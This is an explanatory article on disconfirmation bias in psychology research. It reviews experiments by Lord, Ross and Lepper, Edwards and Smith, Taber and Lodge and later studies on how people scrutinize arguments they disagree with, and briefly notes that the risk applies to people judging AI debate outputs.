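# Disconfirmation bias: why people pick apart arguments they disagree with and wave through those they like

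## What disconfirmation bias is and how it is measured

Disconfirmation bias is the tendency to look harder for faults in an argument one disagrees with than in an argument one agrees with. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly with political and moral questions. In the standard illustration, a supporter and an opponent of capital punishment read the same two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not. The supporter thinks the study that found deterrence was decent and the other was flawed. The opponent thinks the reverse, and both say they feel surer of their views than before. People who judge AI systems face a similar risk, because one proposed way of checking an AI system's answers has a person read arguments for opposite answers and pick a winner, and that person may already favor one of the answers.

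### The 1979 experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the experiment with Stanford undergraduates and reported it in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020) later repeated it and described the original procedure step by step in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Lord, Ross and Lepper first surveyed 151 students in class, asking whether they favored the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their views. They then picked 48 students, 24 on each side, whose answers were consistent and showed strong belief.

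Each student first got a card with only the result of one study, and reported on a scale from -8 to 8 how far it had shifted their views. The student then got a longer card that described the study's method, listed criticisms of it and answered them. The student rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, again from -8 to 8. They then wrote a short essay explaining the ratings and again reported any shift in their views. Finally, the student repeated all these steps with the study that had the opposite result.

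Lord and his colleagues had invented both studies. One compared crime rates in states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers varied which finding and which method came first, so that neither finding always came with the better-looking method. Students were harder on the study that contradicted their views, whichever method it used, according to the summary of the experiment in *Evaluating pros and cons* (1998).

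The students read texts similar to those Guess and Coppock adapted for their rerun. In one of these, researchers compare ten pairs of neighboring states and find a higher murder rate in the state with the death penalty in eight of the pairs. Critics object that ten other pairs might have given the opposite result. The researchers reply that they tried other states and got a similar result, seven out of ten. A determined reader could still object to this reply, but a reader who likes the conclusion could easily accept it and look no further.

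These were the average ratings in 1979:

| Rating, from -8 to 8 | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | -2.1 |
| How well done: study finding no deterrence | -1.6 | -0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | -2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | -1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups preferred the study on their own side, by about three points among supporters and about two among opponents. But opponents scored the study that agreed with them close to zero, so their preference for it came almost entirely from their low opinion of the other one. When Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure online in 2014 with 118 people, the gaps were about the same size (3.2 and 4.1 points for supporters, 2.8 and 2.2 for opponents), but this time opponents gave the study on their side a clearly positive rating for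 quality. The gap therefore seems more stable than the ratings themselves. All 48 students in the 1979 study held strong views, so there were no neutral readers whose ratings could settle whether one side was too harsh or the other too generous.

After reading the short card with only the result, both groups of students said their views had moved in the direction of the evidence. Supporters reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty when told that it did not deter, and opponents reported moving 0.4 points toward it when told that it did. After reading the long card with the details and criticisms, supporters reported becoming more favorable both after the study that contradicted them (by 0.7) and after the one that agreed with them (by 0.8), while opponents reported becoming more opposed after both studies. Over the two studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further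 in favor, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

The experiment could not show whether students looked harder for faults in the study they disagreed with. Lord and his colleagues held that people take agreeable evidence at face value and examine disagreeable evidence critically. On this view, students might accept an unwelcome result on the short card, then search the details on the long card for reasons to reject it. But the main results were ratings, which record only a reader's final judgment. The essays add little, since they asked students to explain ratings they had just given. Other processes could produce the same ratings. Perhaps a supporter of the death penalty simply knows more facts in its favor, and those facts come to mind equally easily whichever study they are reading. That reader would prefer the agreeable study without having examined the other one any more closely.

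Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, point out another problem with the long card, which is that it gave students ready-made criticisms. In an ordinary argument people have to come up with their own objections, and the card may have prompted students to argue with a study they would otherwise have left unchallenged.

The reported hardening of views deserves even more caution. Lord and his colleagues asked students how much their attitudes had changed instead of comparing them before and after the reading. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that made this comparison has found the two sides moving apart. The 1979 study also had no control group that read something else, so it could not isolate the effect of the reading.

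### The terms, and three things that look similar

A *prior belief* is what a person thinks about a claim before reading the arguments at hand. An argument is *congenial* when its conclusion agrees with the reader's prior belief, and *uncongenial* when its conclusion contradicts it. No argument is congenial in itself: the study that found deterrence was congenial to 24 of the Stanford students and uncongenial to the other 24. (Edwards and Smith write "compatible" and "incompatible" for the same thing.)

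The *prior belief effect* is the tendency to rate congenial arguments as stronger than uncongenial ones of equal quality. The 1979 ratings show this effect under the name "biased assimilation". *Scrutiny* is the effort a reader spends looking for faults, and *disconfirmation bias* is the tendency to scrutinize uncongenial arguments more than congenial ones. Either can occur without the other. Someone who rates an uncongenial argument 1 out of 7 as soon as they see its conclusion shows the prior belief effect without any scrutiny. Someone else may spend ten minutes looking for faults in an uncongenial argument, find none, and rate it highly.

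Here, confirmation bias concerns what people choose to read. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, separated it from disconfirmation bias by giving participants two tasks. In one, people picked eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organization stood behind each, so a gun owner could favor arguments from the National Rifle Association. In the other, everyone had to rate the same eight arguments, four on each side, so nobody could avoid the unwelcome ones. Many writers use "confirmation bias" more broadly. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses it to cover both seeking and interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, which makes disconfirmation bias one variety of it.

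Belief bias, a concept from research on logic, is the tendency to accept an invalid syllogism more often when one believes its conclusion. For example, the argument "All dogs are animals; some animals are pets; therefore some dogs are pets" sounds fine but is invalid, since replacing "pets" with "fish" makes the conclusion false while the premises stay true. Edwards and Smith warn against merging belief bias with the prior belief effect. Most accounts treat belief bias as a shortcut people use when the logic gets too hard for them, whereas the prior belief effect appears with simple arguments, when people are judging an argument's strength rather than its formal validity.

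Disconfirmation bias is hardest to separate from motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Such a wish may well drive disconfirmation bias, and Taber and Lodge build their theory on that idea. But people can also pick apart an argument because it contradicts their beliefs, even when they wish it were true. A physicist may hope that a new machine produces free energy and still take the inventor's argument apart because everything she knows counts against it. Nickerson likewise found plenty of one-sided testing where people had nothing at stake. For example, when psychologists ask people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, those who guess "successive even numbers" tend to test only more successive even numbers. If the rule is really "any three increasing numbers", these tests can't show them that their guess is wrong.

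Edwards and Smith left the question of motive open in their account, and it still seems unresolved. According to Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, one of the field's basic unanswered questions is how to tell whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning or from some other process.

### Three measures and what each can miss

Strength ratings are the oldest measure and the easiest to collect. Participants read an argument and rate it on a scale, which for Edwards and Smith ran from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong). Their instructions told participants to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and warned them that this is different from agreeing with it. A supporter of the death penalty, for example, should be able to accept that the risk of executing innocent people is a strong reason for abolition. It is unknown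 how many participants kept to that distinction, so a low rating may only reflect disagreement.

The two sides' arguments also have to be about equally good, or the ratings will reflect a real difference in quality. Edwards and Smith checked this by averaging the ratings from all their participants, which came to 3.53 for one set and 3.57 for the other. A low rating also does not mean that the reader ignored the argument. Guess and Coppock point out that people can rate evidence as poor and still shift their beliefs in the direction it supports.

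The rating gap extends beyond one topic. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) pooled studies of partisan bias, the tendency to judge the same information more favorably when it suits one's politics. They found a modest but consistent average correlation of 0.245, with similar results for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). As in the 1979 study, the ratings cannot show how readers reached their judgments.

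Reading time is a more direct measure of how people process an argument. A computer shows the argument and records how long the reader spends on it, usually without the reader knowing. Edwards and Smith stopped timing when the reader moved on from the argument, before any rating, but Taber and Lodge kept timing until the reader had submitted a rating, so their figures include the time spent choosing a number.

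Reading time is only an indirect measure of fault-finding. People have mostly heard their own side's arguments before, and familiar arguments are quick to read, so an uncongenial argument might take longer simply because it is new. Edwards and Smith considered this objection but did not fully rule it out, because they never measured how familiar the arguments were. They did choose issues on which the two sides reported similar amounts of knowledge, but two people can know equally much about the death penalty and each have heard mainly one side's arguments. Their second experiment controlled knowledge more tightly, with a factual test, but it ran on paper and recorded no reading times.

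People can also read an argument slowly without looking for faults in it. Taber and Lodge found that participants with weak views and little political knowledge spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.

To see what readers do with the extra time, researchers ask them to write down their thoughts and then count the objections. Edwards and Smith gave people three minutes per page and fifteen numbered lines to write on. Two judges read a transcript that did not reveal anyone's prior beliefs and marked each thought as supporting the stated position, refuting it, or ambiguous. They agreed almost perfectly, and only 4.7% of the thoughts were too ambiguous to use. Taber and Lodge sorted thoughts in more detail, separating new facts and comments on the evidence from expressions of feeling. The distinction mattered because a fair number of people wrote only that they disliked the argument,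 and a simple count of negative thoughts would treat that as an objection.

Another weakness of counting is that some people list the same objection twice in different words, as Edwards and Smith found in their own data. One participant, rejecting the claim that gay and lesbian couples should not adopt, wrote that they could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and also as much monitoring and money. That is arguably one point, but it would count as two in a simple tally. A long list may therefore reflect persistence more than a wide search for objections.

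In the first of their experiments, people listed their thoughts only after they had rated all fourteen arguments, and the page in front of them showed a conclusion without its premise. The lists show what a person can say against a position when asked, but they are weaker evidence of what the person thought while reading the argument. The request itself may also have produced objections that would never have come up otherwise.

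Edwards and Smith report reliable correlations between reading time and the number of thoughts people listed. This is the best reason to interpret the extra seconds as scrutiny, because we would expect such correlations if people were using the time to think of objections. They are harder to explain if people were only reading unfamiliar sentences slowly.

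## How people search for objections to an argument they reject

Edwards and Smith proposed that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with because they are searching memory for objections. Their participants read arguments only two sentences long and had nothing to look up, so any objection had to come from what they already knew or could think up on the spot.

### Four steps from reading to rating

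Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that executions bring a risk of killing innocent people, and that the state should therefore abolish them. On Edwards and Smith's model, this happens:

1. The argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own opinion of the death penalty. This takes no effort.
2. The reader compares the conclusion with that opinion. If they agree, the reader goes straight to judging the argument.
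3. If they conflict, the reader deliberately searches memory for anything that would undermine the argument. An objection may attack the premise ("appeals courts catch these mistakes") or the conclusion ("executions deter murder, so we should keep them").
4. The reader combines whatever the search turned up with any other thoughts about the argument, some of which may be perfectly fair, and judges how strong it is.

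An opponent of the death penalty who reads the same argument doesn't deliberately search for objections. That reader may know just as well that appeals courts catch mistakes, but has no reason to think of it, and so rates the argument higher. People start this search when they disagree, and they look only for objections.

In a related model by the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg, people start testing explanations when something unexpected happens. In Edwards and Smith's model, a challenge to a strongly held opinion is enough to make people search for objections. The students in their study met nothing unexpected, since the issues were mostly familiar and the arguments plain. Edwards and Smith include the wish to be accurate among the possible reasons people defend their opinions.

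The model has no rule for when the search for objections stops, so it gives no way to predict how many a reader will collect.

### Two rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that each side has different facts stored in memory and needs no special search to recall them. The 1979 ratings could not rule this out.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, offered another account, in which people who want to reach a particular conclusion search memory for beliefs that would support it, without noticing that they are recalling only part of what they know. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may remember more of their past successes than their failures. Edwards and Smith reasoned that, on this account, a supporter of the death penalty would search for reasons in its favor whichever argument they were reading. Because the search starts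 from the same point each time, it should take the same amount of time and bring up the same number of thoughts.

| Explanation | When the reader searches memory | Thoughts about an uncongenial argument | Time spent on an uncongenial argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Smith's model | Deliberately, and only after a conflict | More than for a congenial one | Longer |
| Different stored facts | The same way every time | As many | No clear prediction |
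| Kunda's account, as Edwards and Smith apply it | Every time, for support for the reader's own view | As many | The same |

Under all three explanations, most of the thoughts people report should favor their own side, so that result would not help distinguish them. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by checking whether people produce more thoughts, and take longer, when they disagree with an argument.

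The prediction of equal reading times is stricter than what Kunda wrote. She allowed that wanting a particular conclusion could make people think for longer or for less time, depending on the circumstances. She also held that people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. That requirement alone might slow them down when they read an argument they disagree with, because they have to come up with the justification for their own view themselves. So longer reading times count against the version of her account that Edwards and Smith tested, but not obviously against the account itself.

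### Experiment 1: fourteen short arguments

Edwards and Smith first gave 112 University of Michigan students a questionnaire that asked how much they agreed with each of 45 statements of opinion, how strongly they felt about it and how much they knew about it. The researchers then chose seven issues on which opinion split about evenly. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students came to the laboratory.

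Each student read fourteen arguments on a computer, one for each side of each issue, in random order and at their own pace. Every argument had one premise and one conclusion. The counterpart to the argument about innocent people, for instance, was that someone who has been executed will never commit another crime, so the death penalty should stay. The researchers wrote the arguments to be moderately strong and open to objections other than dislike of the conclusion. After rating all the arguments, the students listed their thoughts about one conclusion per issue.

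An argument counted as congenial or uncongenial only for students whose opinion lay near either end of the seven-point scale. The published statistics imply that this left around thirty of the 54 students on a typical issue. In this table, "yes" marks a statistically significant difference between uncongenial and congenial arguments in the predicted direction:

| Issue | Rated weaker | Read for longer | More thoughts in total | More refuting thoughts |
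|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolishing the death penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Striking a child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring quotas for minorities | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Parental consent for a minor's abortion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adoption by gay and lesbian couples | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Death sentence for murderers under 16 | No | No | No | No |
| Random blood alcohol checks on drivers | No | No | No | No |

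On five of the seven issues, students rated the argument they disagreed with about half as strong as the one they agreed with, even though they had been told to set agreement aside. An average argument took them about twelve seconds to read. On all seven issues they spent longer on the argument they disagreed with, though on two the difference was small enough to be chance.

The thoughts students listed are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Students listed an average of 3.87 thoughts per conclusion they were shown. When they disagreed with the conclusion, refuting thoughts outnumbered supporting ones by about two to one on three issues and by more than three to one on two others. When they agreed with it, supporting thoughts tended to outnumber refuting ones, but by much less. So students put more effort into attacking the other side's position than into supporting their own.

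The experiment favors the explanation that disagreement prompts people to search for objections, but it doesn't rule out that differences in knowledge also contribute. Edwards and Smith concluded that different stored facts cannot explain the results, because that explanation predicts equally many thoughts whether people agree or disagree. The total number of thoughts therefore distinguishes the two explanations, but it was significantly higher for conclusions people disagreed with on only three of the seven issues. The reading times are more consistent, but the stored-facts explanation makes no clear prediction about them.

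Edwards and Smith also checked whether milder disagreement had any effect. Students with moderate opinions tended to rate each of the fourteen arguments higher if it supported their side, although the correlation was significant for only four. Mild disagreement therefore seems to lower ratings a little. Edwards and Smith did not report reading times for the moderates separately, so it is unclear whether mild disagreement also prompts a search for objections.

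They suspected that the model failed on two issues because students had heard less about them. The death penalty for young murderers and random blood alcohol tests for drivers are in the news less often than abortion, so students may have cared less about defending their views. Students did rate their knowledge lowest on these two issues, at 2.48 each. But adoption by gay and lesbian couples scored 2.50 and showed a strong effect. Students felt least strongly about blood alcohol tests and the death penalty, which tied, yet the death penalty also showed a strong effect. The explanation may still be right, but the students' ratings give it little support.

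### Experiment 2: strong feelings and repeated objections

In the first experiment, students who said they knew more about an issue also felt more strongly about it, so either knowledge or strength of feeling could have produced the results. To separate the two, Edwards and Smith gave 212 Brown University students a survey with fourteen questions about the death penalty, on topics such as deterrence, the cost compared with life imprisonment, and whether violent criminals can reform. They invited back only students who scored close to the average. About two months later, 85 of them read the argument about executing innocent people, rated it and listed their thoughts. Forty-six opposed the death penalty and 39 supported it.

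The researchers also divided the students into those with strong and weak feelings about the issue. How extreme a student's opinion was had almost nothing to do with how strongly they felt. Two students could both be firmly in favor of the death penalty, but one might be fairly calm about it and the other passionate.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the argument much weaker than opponents did and wrote more thoughts about it, 5.21 on average against 3.45. Most of the supporters' thoughts were refutations, but the printed breakdown must be wrong, because its 4.02 refuting and 2.62 supporting thoughts add up to 6.64, more than the 5.21 total. The 2.62 may be a copying mistake, since the same number is given for supporting thoughts among students who agreed with the argument. The main analyses also seem to cover only about 75 of the 85 students, with no explanation in the article.

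Because each person judged only one argument, supporters of the death penalty might have been harsher critics of any argument. Edwards and Smith checked the first experiment, in which everyone had rated arguments on both sides, and found no sign of this on the death penalty issue.

Strong feelings made a difference only when students disagreed with the argument. Among supporters of the death penalty, those with strong feelings wrote more refuting thoughts and rated the argument lower than those with weak feelings. Among opponents, strong feelings did not lead to more supporting thoughts. This fits the model, since strong feelings should matter only for people who are searching for objections. The result for ratings is less certain than the one for thoughts, because the test of whether feelings affected the two sides' ratings differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.07, where the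 usual cutoff is 0.05).

Edwards and Smith also sorted the students' thoughts by theme and counted how often each student returned to the same theme in new words. On three of the seven issues in the first experiment, students repeated themselves somewhat more when they disagreed, but none of these differences quite reached significance. In the second experiment, students clearly repeated themselves more when they disagreed, and almost all of the effect came from those who also felt strongly.

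Edwards and Smith suspect that people judge how badly an argument has failed by how many objections they can raise. If so, repeating an objection in different forms could make the argument seem weaker. A reader might think that courts review every death sentence, that wrongful executions hardly ever happen, and that modern evidence prevents such mistakes. These all amount to one objection, that the risk of executing an innocent person is small, but the reader may count them as three and mark the argument down accordingly. Another reader with a single, decisive objection might rate the same argument higher.

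Edwards and Smith did not test in either experiment whether this last step happens, that is, whether repeating themselves more led students to give lower ratings. Students gave their ratings before writing down their thoughts, so the repetition would have had to happen silently as they read. The idea is plausible, but the experiments show only that angry or committed readers repeat themselves when asked to write down their thoughts.

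It is unclear why people with strong feelings about an issue repeat their objections. Their feelings may keep them arguing after they have used up what they know. Edwards had found in her doctoral research that opinions based on feeling rest on fewer separate facts than opinions based on thought. Alternatively, the argument may upset them, so that they lose track of what they have already written. Edwards and Smith could not tell which explanation was right.

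Other researchers have found that disagreement brings out better thinking. In an experiment reported in *Challenging people's political views and values makes them think even harder* (Erisen, Redlawsk and Erisen, 2017), people read about a political candidate's policy positions. Those who read positions that went against their ideology wrote more opposing thoughts, and these were more complex and gave more causal reasons. The effect on opposing thoughts was strongest among people who knew a lot about politics.

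This need not conflict with the repetition that Edwards and Smith found. They deliberately left out the students who knew most about the death penalty, and people with more knowledge can think of more objections before repeating themselves. The studies also measured different things, and one list of thoughts can contain both a sophisticated objection and several restatements of it. Either way, the extra thinking went mostly into opposing the unwelcome position.

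### Could something else explain the extra effort?

People may feel that they need a reason to reject an argument but not to accept one. Someone who turns down an invitation usually explains why, while someone who accepts just says yes. If readers treat arguments the same way, they will think longer about the ones they reject and list more thoughts about them, even if they don't want to undermine them.

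Edwards and Smith replied that they had asked students to rate the strength of arguments, not to accept or reject them. Students also gave their ratings before they reached the thought-listing task, so they had no reason to expect to have to explain themselves. This answers the objection reasonably well for the ratings and reading times, but it is less convincing for the lists of thoughts, because a student who agreed with a conclusion may have felt there was little to add.

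Familiarity is the more serious alternative explanation, since people may take longer to read arguments they disagree with only because those arguments are newer to them. Edwards and Smith reply, among other things, that the differences in reading time were largest among students with strong feelings, which familiarity would not explain. They cite their second experiment for this, but it includes no reading times, so only its ratings and lists of thoughts can support the point.

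In a later study, *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) recruited 3,001 people online and used five issues less heated than abortion or the death penalty, such as the gold standard and standardized testing in schools. Participants chose a side, then rated reasons for it, reasons against it, or both, on a scale from 1 to 9. To measure familiarity directly, the researchers also asked whether participants had considered each reason before.

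Among people who saw reasons for only one side and kept their original position, those who read supporting reasons rated them 1.78 points higher than those who read opposing reasons. The gap did not change when the researchers controlled for how much people knew about the issue and how many of the reasons were new to them. A gap also appeared among people who said they had picked their side without any reason, which makes it hard to argue that they were just remembering earlier deliberation.

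These gaps are probably somewhat too large because they leave out everyone who changed sides, and the people most likely to switch are those who find the opposing reasons convincing. Stanley and colleagues also measured ratings, not reading times. Their results suggest that the prior belief effect persists when the reasons are new to people, but they cannot show that people in Edwards and Smith's experiment spent the extra seconds looking for faults.

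Familiarity seems to affect how much people think about an argument. *Reasoning about climate change* compared intuitive ratings of arguments with ratings given after deliberation. Deliberation changed the ratings of skeptical arguments but had no significant effect on ratings of arguments for climate change. The researchers suggest that most people had already heard and judged the arguments for climate change, while the skeptical ones were new enough to need thought. If so, some of the extra time in Edwards and Smith's experiment may well have come from unfamiliar arguments.

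In another experiment, reported in *On being drawn to different types of arguments*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen tracked the mouse movements of 249 people as they distinguished well-justified arguments from poorly justified ones. People made more mistakes when an argument's quality conflicted with their beliefs, but in those cases their mistakes took practically the same time as their correct answers. If a slow search for objections were leading people to reject good arguments, one might expect those mistakes to take longer.

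This is weak evidence against Edwards and Smith's model, though. Beliefs and quality conflict when a reader faces either a strong argument they dislike or a weak one they like. Under the model, people would be slow to reject the strong argument and quick to accept the weak one. The average time for these mistakes could therefore be close to the average for correct answers.

### Belief against quality in everyday arguments

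Edwards and Smith used single-premise arguments and tried to make them equally good, so their experiments could not show how much belief matters compared with real differences in quality. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, studied that question in three experiments with arguments like those on social media. The experiments were published in *Cognition* in 2025 and are described in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025).

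In the first experiment, people rated how true they found eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US. They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, for example that the rate of gun homicides in the US is 25 times the average of comparable rich countries. Bad arguments relied on circular reasoning or appeals to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group of 49 people had compared the good and bad versions side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

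Participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreement with the claim affected their ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the argument did. The researchers worried that asking for beliefs first might suggest to people that their beliefs ought to count, so in the second experiment half of the participants rated the arguments before giving their beliefs. The results were the same.

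The third experiment had about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and checked whether the two sides' arguments were equally good. Some of the arguments mixed evidence for and against their own conclusion. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of these arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on both sides still rated the version that matched their own politics higher, which a difference in evidence can hardly explain.

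Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, ran a replication with 152 Americans, based on an early version of the study. Participants rated 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Some arguments were good, some contradicted themselves halfway through, and some mainly reported that a public figure agreed, such as one for legal abortion that cited President Biden's support. People rated the good arguments 0.79 points above the inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above the appeals to authority.

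Agreement with the claim mattered more. Each step on the seven-point belief scale moved the rating about a third of a point in the direction of the reader's belief, for a total of 1.95 points from one end of the scale to the other.

Belief outweighed quality here too, but the margin depends on the comparison. The effect of belief was about a third larger than the gap between good arguments and appeals to authority, and about two and a half times the gap between good and inconsistent arguments. The belief effect also compares the most extreme believers with the most extreme disbelievers, while the quality gap depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. With sillier arguments, quality would probably have mattered more. The three-to-one ratio therefore describes one set of arguments and is not a general rule about how people reason.

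Belief affected the ratings of good and bad arguments about equally, so better evidence did not make people's ratings less partisan. An earlier talk, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023), reported a second analysis, which sorted the ratings into "strong" and "weak" and measured how well people told good arguments from bad ones. This analysis suggested that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling them apart. The researchers thought the results might differ because the two analyses make different assumptions.

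The basic finding has held up so far, although much of the evidence comes from the same group of researchers. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the 2024 study and classes it as a success. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two experiments in which 840 British adults rated arguments about immigration and asylum.

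Ratings alone don't show what causes the effect. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested one possible mechanism, close to the stored-facts explanation, in a follow-up titled *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. Perhaps an argument people agree with reminds them of related knowledge, which they then mistake for part of the argument. If so, they should be more likely to say they recognize statements they agree with, whether or not they had read them.

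The researchers had 112 people rate eight arguments and then gave them a surprise memory test. Belief again affected the ratings more than argument quality did (1.2 points compared with 0.68). But overall, people were no more likely to think they had seen statements that fit their beliefs than statements that didn't. A small difference, a quarter of a point on a six-point scale, appeared only for the inconsistent arguments, where the test was harder.

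This makes it less likely that agreeable arguments seem strong because readers fill them in from memory. It leaves open Edwards and Smith's explanation that disagreeable arguments seem weak because readers look for objections. The memory test covered only statements that were, or could have been, in the arguments, so it could not detect objections readers came up with themselves.

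## Political arguments: extra reading time, more objections, and whether opinions harden

Edwards and Smith wrote their own two-sentence arguments, which were quite unlike those people meet in real political disputes. Taber and Lodge, political scientists at Stony Brook University, thought such arguments were too tame to provoke much bias, so they took theirs from groups that campaign on the issues. They also wanted to know whether people who read both sides end up holding their original view more firmly, which ratings and reading times cannot show.

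### Real arguments and a request to be fair

In Taber and Lodge's theory, feeling comes before thought. For example, the name Hillary Clinton triggers liking or dislike before a person recalls that she was a senator, and that feeling then steers their reasoning even when they are trying to be fair. Taber and Lodge expected the most bias from people with strong views, who are motivated to defend them, and from people who know a lot about politics, who can use that knowledge to counter arguments.

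The researchers ran two nearly identical experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses. Each student chose arguments to read on one issue, either gun control or affirmative action, and rated a fixed set of eight arguments on the other. The arguments came from sources such as the National Rifle Association, the civil rights group NAACP and the platforms of the two main parties. The researchers edited them so that the two sides matched in length and reading difficulty, and tested them on other students to check that both sides seemed about equally strong.

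To discourage bias, Taber and Lodge told students to set their feelings aside, rate the arguments fairly, and expect to explain the controversy to other students afterwards. They measured political knowledge with a 17-question quiz that included, for example, what proportion of Congress can override a presidential veto. They compared the top third of students with the bottom third on knowledge and, separately, on strength of feeling.

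Students rated arguments they agreed with higher despite the instructions, and the effect was generally larger among those who knew more or felt more strongly. But each third of the students contained only about 17 to 24 people per issue and experiment, and the pattern was uneven. On gun control in the first experiment, the least informed students were as biased as the best informed.

When students could choose what to read, 70 to 75% of the arguments the knowledgeable ones picked came from their own side. For example, knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

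### A few extra seconds

On average, the students spent only one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The published statistics imply that this test covered only about 110 of the 262 students, presumably because it left out the middle thirds on knowledge and strength of feeling. The average therefore doesn't describe the class as a whole.

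The gap was larger among knowledgeable students and those with strong views, who spent 4 to 7 seconds (25 to 50%) longer on arguments they disagreed with. That implies they spent about fifteen seconds on an argument they agreed with, including the time to choose a rating. Both differences between groups were statistically significant. Students with weak views and little knowledge spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.

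Students also spent longer on opposing arguments in the task where they chose their own reading, by about two seconds on average and by more than five among knowledgeable students. This is a useful check because they had picked those arguments themselves and did not have to rate them.

To find out what students did with the few extra seconds, Taber and Lodge asked those in the second experiment to list their thoughts about four of the eight arguments, two on each side. They wrote about 2.5 thoughts per argument. Students listed more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with than about those they agreed with, and nearly all their thoughts about the opposing arguments were attacks. When they brought in new facts or arguments of their own, these overwhelmingly supported the view they already held.

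Knowledgeable students wrote more thoughts overall, and their lists were more one-sided. Less knowledgeable students showed the same pattern more weakly. This fits the idea that people search their memory for objections, since students who know more should find more of them. Knowing about politics did not make students more even-handed. It may have made their objections better, but Taber and Lodge counted thoughts without judging their quality.

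The results match Edwards and Smith's on the main point. The size of the effect also seems to depend heavily on the reader, which may be why Edwards and Smith, who left out people with moderate opinions, found larger differences.

### Did the students' opinions harden?

People who readily accept arguments they like and look for flaws in the others should finish a balanced set of arguments with more reasons for their own side than they began with. Taber and Lodge therefore predicted attitude polarization, though they knew the evidence for it was poor. The 1979 result rested on students' own reports of change, and studies that measured opinions directly, including ones by Miller and colleagues in 1993 and by Kuhn and Lao in 1996, had not found the two sides moving apart.

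Taber and Lodge had two explanations for the failures. The first was that the arguments were too dull to set off strong feelings. The second was that many studies used a single question, so people with extreme views had already ticked the last box and could not give a more extreme answer later. Taber and Lodge therefore asked six questions about each issue, before and after each task, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favor).

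The researchers then drew the line that best predicts students' later scores from their earlier ones. Its slope is 1 if nobody changes, below 1 if students drift toward the middle, and above 1 if the differences between them grow. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27, so a student who started at 0.8 would finish at about 0.87, and one who started at 0.3 would finish at about 0.23. Careless or random answers usually pull the slope below 1, so a slope above 1 is unlikely to arise by accident.

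These are the slopes for both experiments combined, with about forty students in each group. One star marks a slope above 1 that is significant at the 10% level, and two stars mark one that is significant at the usual 5% level or better:

| Task and issue | Least knowledgeable | Most knowledgeable | Weakest views | Strongest views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating arguments, affirmative action | 1.20** | 1.27** | 1.02 | 1.30** |
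| Rating arguments, gun control | 0.76 | 1.15* | 0.91 | 1.21* |
| Choosing arguments, affirmative action | 0.93 | 1.33** | 1.10 | 1.18** |
| Choosing arguments, gun control | 1.04 | 1.22* | 1.14 | 1.18 |

Views on affirmative action clearly hardened among knowledgeable students and those who felt strongly. Views on gun control changed in the same direction, but the results were significant only by the looser standard. Taber and Lodge also found hardening among the students whose ratings or choices were most one-sided, and none among the most even-handed. They took this as the direct link between biased reading and polarization that earlier research had missed.

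The one-sided ratings may not have caused the students' opinions to harden. Every student read arguments, so there was no comparison group that answered the six questions twice without reading anything in between. Thinking about affirmative action for several minutes might harden a person's opinion whatever they read. The students with the most one-sided ratings may also have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, strong commitment to the issue could have produced both the one-sided ratings and the hardening.

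The choosing task also can't separate disconfirmation bias from confirmation bias, because students picked which arguments to read. A student who opens six arguments from the National Rifle Association and two from its opponents may become more opposed to gun control because they read mostly one side, even if they weighed every argument fairly. Only the rating task, where everyone saw four arguments on each side, can provide evidence about disconfirmation bias.

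In the second experiment, half of the students wrote out their thoughts before answering the final questions about their views, and half did so afterwards. Writing their objections down first made no difference to polarization. This is mild evidence against the idea that opinions harden because people think up objections, though the students may have already thought of them while reading.

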